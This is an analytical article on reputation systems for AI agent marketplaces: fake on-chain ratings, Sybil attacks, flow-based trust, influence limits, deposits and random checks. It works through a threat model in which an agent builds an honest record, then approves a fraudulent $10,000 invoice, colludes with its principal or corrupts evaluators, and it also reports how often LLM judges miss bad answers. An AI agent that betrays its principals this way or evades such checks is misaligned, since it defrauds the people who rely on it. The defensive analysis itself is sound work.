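| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a transaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
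| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged ratings are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Of more than 173,000 registered agents, few seem to do anything. Even the figure of 3% to 15% may be too high, because a declared service is only an entry in a file, and nobody tested whether the services worked as described. The same description of a trading agent appears in 49,187 registrations, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations and little activity.

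An empty registration can have an honest purpose. Some platforms register agents in bulk and hand them out to users, and an owner may want to reserve a number before the agent is ready. It is harder to explain why so many empty registrations have ratings. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a description file at the end of the study.

### Ratings without transactions

The only rule the reputation registry enforces about who may rate an agent is that its owner and authorised operators may not. An owner can get around this by opening another account. Reviewers can attach proof of payment, but few do, and the registry neither requires nor checks it.

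Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers had paid for services without mentioning it. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent a payment of the kind used by x402, a popular system for payments between agents. They may have paid another way or used a free service, so this doesn't prove that they invented their ratings, but there is very little evidence to support those ratings.

An earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* let clients rate an agent only with the agent's signed permission. This would have stopped strangers, such as competitors, from attacking the agent's score, but the agent's owner could still have authorized his own fake clients. A bad agent could also have refused permission to clients it expected to complain. The draft conceded that Sybil attacks, which use many fake identities, would remain possible.

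The ratings don't share a scale either. The draft limited scores to between 0 and 100, but the live registry accepts almost any number. On Base, 730 entries above 100 record revenue. On Ethereum, some ratings labeled "review" are out of 5 and others are out of 100. For 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between their average scores on the two networks was 0.05, so an agent's score on one network barely helped predict its score on the other.

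The designers warned against relying on a plain average of all ratings and expected other services to work out which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues report that this layer of reviewer reputation doesn't exist yet, and that any service that tries to build it will have to start from the same ratings.

### How many fake ratings move a score?

If ratings have no limits, an agent's owner can raise its average to any target with a single rating. For an agent with n ratings averaging m, a rating of (n + 1) × t − n × m moves the average to t, whether t is higher or lower than m. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to 0.

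If no rating can exceed 100, the owner needs more of them:

number of top ratings = n × (t − m) / (100 − t), rounded up

If an agent has n ratings averaging m, they fall short of a target average t by n × (t − m) in total, and each new rating of 100 makes up 100 − t of this. An agent with 20 ratings averaging 85 therefore needs 10 ratings of 100 to reach 90. Most agents have far fewer than 20 ratings. The average number per agent is 2.0 on Ethereum, 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain and 4.3 on Base. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the median agent needs only one rating of 100 to reach 90, so the cost in the table is the fee for posting one rating.

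Damaging a competitor takes even less effort. If the competitor has 20 ratings averaging 95, two ratings of 0 bring the average below 90, because each zero is 90 points below that threshold.

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean. The median is the middle rating, so one extreme value has little effect on it. The table shows how many fake ratings an attacker needs if an agent's 20 honest ratings are all the same.

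| Attack | Average, no limits | Average, ratings from 0 to 100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a score of 85 to 90 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Lower a score of 95 to below 90 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

Using the median rating makes damaging a competitor's score ten times as much work and inflating one's own twice as much. But the attacker still only has to match the number of honest ratings. At the median fee on Base, matching the 1,552 ratings of the most-rated agent would cost about $4. A limit on ratings per reviewer would stop a single account from rating the same agent 1,181 times, as one did on Base, but an attacker can open more accounts.

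There isn't much to steal yet. Among agents on Base with payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received only $0.70 in total, though that is 259 times the cost of manipulating its score. The study didn't examine whether anyone lost money because of a false rating.

### Tracing reviewers to a common funder

A new account on these networks normally needs some currency to pay its first fee, and the ledger records which account sent it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer to the account that first funded it, then to the account that first funded that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers that traced back to the same account.

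This method can flag innocent people. Thousands of unrelated customers may withdraw their first funds from the same cryptocurrency exchange, and a platform may pay the first fees of all its users. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were programs rather than ordinary accounts, but they don't mention excluding exchanges, and they give no error rate.

The flagging rule can also miss real coordination if an attacker funds each account from a different source or uses a program to distribute the money. In the study's clearest case, an operator on Base funded 80 reviewer accounts through a program. Each account gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 then did nothing more. The rule left these accounts out because a program funded them, and the researchers found the pattern through a separate analysis.

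Some flagged groups are hard to explain as coincidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that network. But 73% of those ratings were exactly 70, which is an odd score to give if the aim is to make an agent look good. For agents that also had unflagged ratings, Xiong and colleagues compared scores with and without the flagged ones. The flagged ratings had typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum, but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed them on Base.

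So only the Ethereum figures look like flattery. On the other two networks, many of the flagged ratings could come from automated rating services, or from people trying to create the appearance of activity. A rating service that uses 50 accounts may be honest, but its ratings still represent only one opinion. Xiong and colleagues suggest limiting the influence of each funder or group. This seems fairer than deleting all its ratings, which they did to measure the damage. The limit depends on grouping accounts correctly, so it would work best if accounts were reliably tied to their principals.

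They also recommend that every rating refer to a real payment. This would help less than it seems to, because an owner can pay his own agent from a second account and keep the money, minus a fee that *Anduin* puts at $0.017 on average.

### Why a better formula isn't enough

An average and a median are both easy to manipulate with fake accounts, but perhaps a cleverer formula would work. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil attacks. As Traupman explains, a reputation is symmetric if it stays the same when we relabel the participants. Only the pattern of ratings matters, not who anyone is. (A rule that gives everyone the same score is a trivial exception, and useless.)

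Suppose an attacker copies the whole market by creating a fake account for every real one and repeating every rating among the fakes. The real and fake markets then have identical rating patterns, so a symmetric function must give the attacker's copy of the best agent the same score as the original. On Base, posting copies of all 122,798 ratings would cost about $330 at the median fee, plus the cost of registering the copied agents.

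The theorem is about a fixed set of ratings, so it doesn't rule out favouring older accounts, which an attacker can't backdate. But favouring them puts newcomers at a disadvantage, and a patient attacker can open accounts early and wait.

The other solution is to give up symmetry and start from someone the attacker can't copy. EigenTrust does this by reserving a share of trust for a few peers chosen in advance. A buyer can also start from its own payment history, because an attacker can copy every provider the buyer has paid but can't add payments to the copies to that history.

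Flow-based trust builds on this. Each link between two participants has a capacity, based for instance on how much one has paid the other. A candidate's score is the maximum flow, the largest amount that could pass from the buyer to the candidate through all the links at once. The attacker can create links of any capacity among his own accounts, but flow from the buyer can reach them only through links from honest participants. If those links have a total capacity of 5, none of his accounts can score more than 5, however many he opens.

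All of the fake accounts can score 5, though. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that maximum flow stops any fake account from outscoring its owner, but doesn't limit the fake accounts' total reputation. If a score of 5 is enough to be trusted with a $5 job, an attacker with 100 accounts could take 100 such jobs and steal $500.

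### Making the attacker pay honest providers

*Anduin*, by researchers at the payments company Circle, tests flow-based trust on real payment records. Suppose a company has paid provider P, and another buyer has paid both P and provider Q. The company has never used Q, but has some reason to consider it because a buyer with similar needs has paid it.

To get a fake Q recommended this way, an attacker has to create buyers that pay P, which is honest and keeps the money. Q's score provably can't exceed the total the fake buyers have paid the company's existing providers, however many fake buyers there are.

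They compared several versions. Suppose the company has paid P $4, a second buyer has paid P and Q $8 each, and a third has paid each of them $1. Plain maximum flow gives Q a score of 4, because no more than $4 can leave the company. This limit often leaves many candidates with the same score, so the best-performing version multiplies the company's link to P by the number of buyers who connect P to Q. Here that doubles the link to $8 and raises Q's score to 8.

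The full data cover 66 million x402 payments between March and August 2026, worth $6.1 million in total. To test the rankings, the researchers took 90 days of payments and looked at 813 buyers who then tried an established provider they hadn't used before. They checked how often each method had ranked that provider first, then calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to put a fake provider at or near the top of all 813 lists.

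| Ranking method | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-five place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers a provider has | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 |
| Number of its buyers who share a provider with the company | 23.2% | $358 | $138 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 |
| Best-performing version of *Anduin* | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 |

The best version is about as accurate as counting shared buyers and 23 times as expensive to manipulate. Manipulating it costs $8,259, which is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent over the 90 days. Getting a top-five place costs only 4% of that spending.

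An attack that costs 20% of what the buyers have spent would still be profitable if they spent the same amount again over the next 90 days and the attacker captured more than a fifth of it. The biggest buyer is an even better target, because it had spent $12,612 and first place on its list costs $291, so the attacker would need to capture less than 3% of its spending. But first place doesn't guarantee a sale. Even in the best version, the provider that a buyer actually chose was in first place less than a quarter of the time.

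The attacks were calculated rather than carried out, and the 813 buyers are a small and unusual group. Of 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, only 3,656 bought anything in the following 30 days. The accuracy test measures which provider a buyer chose next, not whether that provider did good work.

When links counted the number of different days on which a buyer had paid a provider, accuracy rose to 25.5%. Attackers would also have to wait as well as pay. The researchers left this method out of their cost comparison because they couldn't put a price on waiting.

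### When the good service was real

Both studies deal with fabricated trust, but an agent can also earn genuine ratings and payments by doing good work for real clients. If it later betrays them, its record contains nothing false to detect. Payment records are especially weak evidence because a client who pays in advance leaves the same record whether the work turns out well or badly. A dissatisfied client may not come back, but that is also weak evidence, since 51% of buyer–provider pairs in the *Anduin* data had only one payment.

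The proof in *Anduin* excludes this case. It assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's existing providers, and that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker's target provider. If the attacker controls even one of the buyer's existing providers, the best-performing version can be very cheap to manipulate.

Suppose an agent does one honest job for the company and earns $1. Its principal then creates 1,000 fake buyers, and each pays $1 to that agent and $1 to a second agent that the principal also owns. The principal keeps all of this money except $34 in fees for the 2,000 payments. The formula multiplies the company's $1 link by 1,000, so the second agent gets a score of 1,000 without having worked for anyone. Plain maximum flow would limit its score to 1, but that version ranked the right provider first for only 4.8% of buyers.

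The first agent doesn't need this trick. The company has already hired it and was satisfied with its work, so the agent can wait for a more valuable job. The damage it can do depends on how much the company lets it handle.

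## What limits the loss when a betrayal is not foreseen?

A track record can't reveal an intention that an agent hasn't yet acted on. Forgetting and heavier penalties take effect only after the first bad act, and an evidence gate doesn't stop agent A in the invoice example, because its good record is all on invoices. But a group can limit in advance how much it could lose from one betrayal.

With log-odds weights and no other protection, A's vote for the fake invoice costs the company $10,000. The example has assumed that B and C both spot the fake. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both reject it only 64% of the time. If A, B and C had equal votes, the company would still pay 36% of the time, an expected loss of $3,600. If it ignored A and tossed a coin whenever B and C disagreed, it would pay 20% of the time and lose $2,000 on average. Limiting A's influence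 can't remove this $2,000 loss, because it comes from honest mistakes by B and C.

Reid and colleagues stress that the available controls depend on who governs the agents. A company that runs all three agents can change the voting rule immediately. In an open market, it can still check what it receives, but deposits and shared limits on payments need a system that other participants also accept.

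### Weighting the record by stake

If the company scales each past answer by its value relative to the item being decided, A can't overrule B and C after 20 small invoices, as calculated earlier. Any two agents can then outvote the third, so the expected loss is $3,600, the same as with equal votes.

Few of the older reputation systems took the value of a transaction into account. Among those studied in *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013), only Trunits did. A version of Trunits was also the only system that made value imbalance unprofitable in Kerr and Cohen's simulation.

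The drawback is that the company learns little from small invoices about whom to trust with large ones. If an honest A would be right 95% of the time, following A alone would be slightly better than a head count, which is right 94.4% of the time. If every mistake on a large invoice costs $10,000, the head count costs the company $60 more per large invoice when A is honest and saves it $6,400 when A is lying. The head count is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about a 1% chance that A will betray the company on a given large invoice.

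To defeat this measure, A has to be honest about large invoices too. Being honest about six genuine $10,000 invoices would give it enough weight to outvote B and C, if those two continued to get eight out of ten right. A loses nothing by being honest about a genuine invoice, and a supplier planning a fraud could first sell the company real, expensive goods.

### Capping one agent's share of the vote

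A cap on each agent's share of the vote works however long A's record is. If no agent can hold half of the vote, A always needs at least one other agent to approve the fake. With only three agents, the expected loss is again $3,600, but a cap works much better in a larger team. Suppose A is on a team with nine honest agents that are each right 80% of the time, and the company pays only if more than half of the weighted vote is in favour.

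| A's share of the vote | Chance that the company pays the fake | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 100% | $10,000 |
| 40% | 56% | $5,600 |
| 25% | 8.6% | $860 |
| 10% (equal votes) | 2.0% | $200 |

A cap of 25% still lets a good agent count as much as three ordinary ones, but it lowers accuracy when one agent is much better than the rest.

An adversary can get around the cap by running several agents. Two agents at the 25% limit hold half of the vote, so they get a majority if just one honest agent makes a mistake and votes with them. With eight honest agents, at least one makes such a mistake 83% of the time. The cap therefore has to apply to each principal, or to each group of agents that share a model, and the company has to know which agents belong together.

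Under a stricter rule, all three agents in the original team would have to approve any large payment. The fake invoice would then get through only if B and C both missed it, which happens 4% of the time, so the expected loss is $400. But the team would also hold up 39% of genuine large invoices if A is honest and 95% accurate, and a dishonest A could hold up all of them.

### The influence limiter

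A fixed cap applies equally to a proven expert and a newcomer. *The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) instead lets an agent's influence grow, but never beyond the credit it could lose. The method was designed for recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from other people's ratings, and which sellers try to manipulate with fake ones.

The system processes raters one at a time, and each rating adjusts its current prediction for the item. When the user later gives a verdict on the item, the system works out whether each rating reduced or increased the prediction's error, and raises or lowers that rater's credit accordingly. On the next item, it shrinks the rater's effect on the prediction so that the worst possible harm is no greater than the rater's current credit.

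Under this method, an agent earns nothing for agreeing with a prediction that is already right, because its agreement doesn't change the error. This is unlike the Beta score, which rewards an agent for every correct answer, including those that everyone else also got right.

Each rater starts with a small credit of c/n, where n is the number of false identities the operator wants to guard against and c is the total damage it will accept. Since credit can't fall below zero, for every rater

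total harm − total improvement ≤ c/n

An attacker with up to n identities can therefore do at most c of net damage across all items. This bound holds however many of the other raters are honest. It also holds when false identities work together, because if one misleads the group so that another can correct the error, the first loses as much credit as the second gains. In their 2008 summary of the work, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami add that a rater seeking the most influence does best by rating honestly.

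The method can be adapted to invoices by counting errors in dollars. Suppose A starts with a credit of $1, while B and C already have full influence. Before A answers, the company has a 20% chance of being wrong, so a $100 invoice carries an expected loss of $20. With $1 of credit, A may decide a $100 invoice only 1% of the time, which limits the loss it can cause to $1 on average. If A is always right, its credit grows by about 20% per invoice and reaches about $38 after 20 invoices.

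With $38 of credit, A gets to decide the fake $10,000 invoice only 0.38% of the time. This adds about $30 to the $2,000 the company can expect to lose through B's and C's mistakes. A has already saved the company $37, so it has done no net damage. This limit depends on counting errors in dollars. If every invoice counted the same, credit earned on small invoices would give A full influence over the large one, and the problem of value imbalance would return.

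The drawback is that the group ignores some good advice. An agent as good as A would have saved the company $400 over those 20 invoices, instead of $37, if it had decided all of them. A needs about 25 invoices to gain full influence over a $100 decision. To guard against ten times as many false identities, the company would cut the starting credit to 10 cents, and A would then need about 13 more invoices.

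Resnick and Sami proved in their 2007 paper that the information lost from each honest rater, totalled over all items, is at most on the order of log(n/c). They later proved that any method with the same guarantee must lose about that much in the worst case. The group can't distinguish a well-informed newcomer from a lucky guesser without seeing many ratings, so it has to limit the influence of both. Therefore, no useful system can withstand an unlimited number of false identities.

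A static limit on influence, such as the one attributed to Wagman and Conitzer, can prevent damage on any single item. The influence limiter bounds only the net damage, so an agent that has saved a group $50,000 could then cost it $50,000 at once. The bound also covers only the immediate effect of each rating. In a recommender system, ratings also affect later predictions about other items, and an attacker could exploit that without losing credit. Credit also depends on verdicts, so A keeps its credit if nobody discovers that an invoice was fake.

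### How large does a deposit have to be?

Escrow leaves the agent's influence alone and makes betrayal expensive. In the market that Lei and colleagues simulated, an honest high-quality sale earned $4 and a fake earned $6, minus the $8 deposit if the seller got caught. Let q be the chance of getting caught. A fake then earns 6 − 8q on average, which is less than 4 once q exceeds 2/8. Cheating therefore stops paying when buyers catch more than a quarter of the fakes. In general, the deposit deters a seller that cares only about money if

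deposit > extra gain from cheating / chance of getting caught

The required deposit grows in proportion to the stake and shrinks as checks become more frequent.

| Chance of getting caught | Deposit for an extra gain of $100 | Deposit for an extra gain of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200 | $20,000 |
| 25% | $400 | $40,000 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the company receives the forfeited deposit, an amount just large enough to deter cheating also covers the loss on average. With a 25% chance of recovering $40,000, the company gets back $10,000 on average.

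*SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to groups in which a fraud needs several approvals. If it needs two, and each approver has its own deposit, a briber must compensate each of them for the risk, so each deposit can be half as large. An approver without a deposit may accept any bribe worth more than its future work, and a new identity's future work may be worth almost nothing.

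A larger deposit doesn't make anyone more likely to notice the fraud, and the chance of getting caught is often the least certain number in the formula for setting the deposit. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of rules for agent economies, uses 50% for its middle level of checking, in which other agents repeat the work and a language model compares the results. That figure is the midpoint of an assumed range. If the true chance were 10%, a deposit based on 50% would be a fifth of the required size.

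*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) simulated deposits that compensate people for damage done by agents. Deposits equal to half the maximum payout left losses of 6,260 units, and deposits equal to the full maximum left 4,760. Larger deposits did not reduce losses further, because each payout was still capped. In a separate test, losses were about five times the baseline when claims were inflated and nobody challenged them.

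A deposit ties up money. If sellers in the simulated market had to pay the $8 deposits out of their budget of $18 per round, each could produce and back only one high-quality unit instead of four. Lei and colleagues note that honest profit would then shrink towards what sellers can earn from low-quality goods.

Honest mistakes add to the cost. Suppose one large invoice in a hundred is fake, agent B misses a fifth of the fakes, and each wrong approval has a 25% chance of being caught. If B loses a $40,000 deposit when caught, it would lose an average of $20 per large invoice and would have to charge at least that much. If only wrong approvals carry a penalty, B can avoid it by rejecting every invoice it is unsure about. Sun and colleagues suggest compensation and cheap appeals to counter this.

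A fixed deposit soon becomes too small for an agent whose business is growing, so Gatta and colleagues model a deposit that is a share of the money the agent handles. In their baseline, the agent earns a 6% fee and can steal 70% of that money. If it discounts the future by 10% per round, the fees on each dollar of steady business are worth 60 cents, less than the 70 cents it could steal, so more business makes betrayal more tempting. A deposit of 20% reduces the net gain from theft to 50 cents per dollar. If holding the deposit costs 2% of its value per round, the fees are still worth 56 cents, and more business makes the agent more loyal. But Gatta and colleagues assume that a thief always loses the deposit. If that happened only half the time, theft would gain 60 cents on average, which is again more than the fees are worth.

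An adversary can also reuse one deposit across several jobs. A $40,000 deposit is enough to deter one $10,000 fraud at a 25% chance of getting caught, but not ten at the same time, so each job needs its own deposit. The adversary can also target the evaluator who decides whether the work was good. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes four ways to do this: bribing the evaluator, filling the pool of evaluators with false identities, secretly running both the evaluator and the agent under review, and replacing the evaluator just before the assignment takes effect. It recommends requiring deposits from evaluators too, selecting them at random, and monitoring for unusual approval patterns.

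### Checking large items whatever the reputation

The company can also check some invoices regardless of who approved them. If the checks are reliable, checking a random quarter of all invoices before paying reduces the expected loss on the fake to $7,500. At $20 per check, this costs an average of $105 for the 21 invoices. Checking only invoices of $1,000 or more costs $20 and is certain to stop the fake.

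Random checks are more useful with a deposit. If the check comes before payment, a caught agent loses its deposit and doesn't receive the $10,000 it tried to steal. With 25% of invoices checked, this reduces the deposit needed from $40,000 to $30,000. The company can announce the percentage, but it should randomly select the invoices only after the agents have voted.

An adversary can evade a fixed threshold by staying below it. A's principal could send ten fake invoices for $999 each instead of one for $10,000. If the company checks 10% of small invoices at random, there is a 35% chance that it checks none of the ten. To prevent this, the company could set a running limit of, say, $1,000 on the total of unverified payments that rest on A's vote. A's principal could then steal at most $1,000 before someone checked, but honest payments would sometimes have to wait.

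All this assumes that the checker recognises a fake. Sun and colleagues had language models judge 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, approved 19 of the 72 answers that people had rated as inadequate and withheld approval from 19 of the 48 good ones. Requiring approval from a second model, Gemma 4 E4B, reduced the wrong approvals only to 17, because Gemma approved all but two of the 19 inadequate answers and returned no usable vote on those two.

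Adding a third model reduced wrong approvals to 13 when all three had to agree, but raised them to 34 under majority voting. These were small models judging helpfulness, so the rates don't carry over to invoices. Still, a second check may add very little when the checkers make the same mistakes. If a check missed fakes as often as Qwen approved inadequate answers, checking every large invoice would leave an expected loss of about $2,600. Phoning the supplier on a number already on file would be better than asking another model, because it would provide evidence the agents didn't have.

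### Can the group hide which items matter?

A trust-then-defect attack depends on telling large items from small ones. In the earlier example, 5% of items had a stake of 100 and the rest had a stake of 1. An adversary that can see the stakes gains 100 from its one betrayal. If it can't see them, it has to pick an item at random and gains 5.95 on average.

The company could remove the amount from each invoice before showing it to the agents. But agents often need the amount to recognize a fake, and without it honest agents couldn't take more care over large invoices. An agent might also guess the amount from the supplier or a description of the goods. Hiding the stakes makes more sense when they don't affect the answer, such as when an agent translates a sentence that may or may not end up in a contract.

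The company can also leave the amounts visible and mix in test invoices. If nine out of ten large invoices are tests with known answers, an agent that lies about a large invoice chosen at random has a 90% chance of exposing itself and gaining nothing. The company has to pay for the extra work, and the tests must look real.

Neither method stops A, because its principal sent the fake invoice. A and its principal can agree on a supplier name or an invoice number in advance, and A can then answer everything else honestly, including every test. Hiding the stakes works against an adversary looking for any valuable opportunity, but not against one that creates its own. A random check after the vote works against both, because A can't know whether the company will pick that invoice to check.

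### Limiting what buyers can lose to false identities

In an open market, flow-based trust limits what each false identity can score, but not what many of them can take together. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, solve this problem by reserving trust as buyers use it. Their system, published in October 2026, lets a payment through only if the trust links from the buyer to the provider, directly or through others, have enough capacity for the full amount. The system reserves that capacity at once, so no other payment can use it. The buyer's feedback then settles the matter:

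- After positive feedback, the system releases the capacity and adds a direct link from the buyer to the provider, equal to the payment.
- After neutral feedback, or none before the deadline, it only releases the capacity.
- After negative feedback, it deletes the capacity for good.

If honest participants have two $10 links into a group of adversaries, all honest buyers together can have at most $20 at risk with that group at any moment, whether it has four identities or 10,000. A new provider can get a starting link from a participant trusted from the outset, but must pay a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity.

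Zhang, Luo and Kate tested AgentValve on artificial networks and on a trust network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, adding up to 10,000 false identities. Two simple policies, based on the number and the value of positive ratings, let 10,000 times as much money go to the adversaries as with one identity. With AgentValve, the amount stayed the same. The bound is proved, so the test mainly shows that the program implements it correctly.

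A payment over a direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in network fees, roughly three times as much as an ordinary transfer. The bigger drawback is that the system blocks honest payments. In a sample of 100 payments of about $12 or less on the Ethereum network, it let through at most 50. The links couldn't carry 44 of the others, and limits on the length and number of paths ruled out the remaining six. The system let nearly all payments through on denser artificial networks, so it should block fewer if the market grows.

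A malicious buyer can also damage trust between honest participants by paying through them and then leaving negative feedback. The system limits this damage to a fixed multiple of what the buyer has paid honest providers. In the tests on Ethereum data, the average multiple never exceeded 3.6.

The bound limits what buyers can lose at one moment, but Zhang, Luo and Kate state that it doesn't limit losses over time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the system releases the capacity and the adversary can use it again. Good service also creates new capacity. Once the company has bought $2,000 of goods from a supplier and been satisfied with them, the supplier has a direct link of $2,000 and can take that much in one betrayal. Unlike credit in the influence limiter, this trust costs the supplier nothing, because the company paid for the goods. The bound also covers only the payment.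 An agent paid $1 to check an invoice can still cause a $10,000 loss by approving it.

### The same invoice under each measure

In the table, A votes to pay the fake $10,000 invoice after 20 honest rounds, and B and C each reject it 80% of the time. The company uses log-odds weights unless another voting rule is given.

| Measure | Expected loss | Main price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | |
| Record weighted by stake | $3,600 | Skill on small invoices counts for little on large ones |
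| No agent has half of the vote | $3,600 | A real expert can't overrule the others |
| All three must approve | $400 | Delays 39% of genuine large invoices |
| Influence limiter, $1 starting credit | $2,030 | Uses little of a good newcomer's advice |
| $40,000 deposit, 25% chance of getting caught | $0 after average recovery | Ties up money and penalises honest mistakes |
| Reliable check on a random 25% | $7,500 | $5 per invoice on average |
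| Reliable check on every large invoice | $0 | $20 per large invoice, and some delay |
| AgentValve, supplier already trusted with $2,000 | Up to $2,000 | Blocks many honest payments in a sparse network |

The AgentValve figure assumes that the supplier sends a smaller fake, because the system would refuse the $10,000 payment outright. The deposit is the only measure that depends on A's principal caring about money. A competitor that wants to harm the company might willingly forfeit the $40,000, and the company would recover that money only if it discovered the fraud.

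Changing how votes count can't reduce the loss below what B and C let through by mistake, unless the company is willing to hold up more genuine invoices. Adding a check after the vote can reduce it further. If all three agents must approve and a checker that misses 26% of fakes then reviews every large invoice, the expected loss falls to about $100, provided that the checker's mistakes are independent of the agents' mistakes. If the checker misses every fake that B and C both miss, the loss stays at $400.
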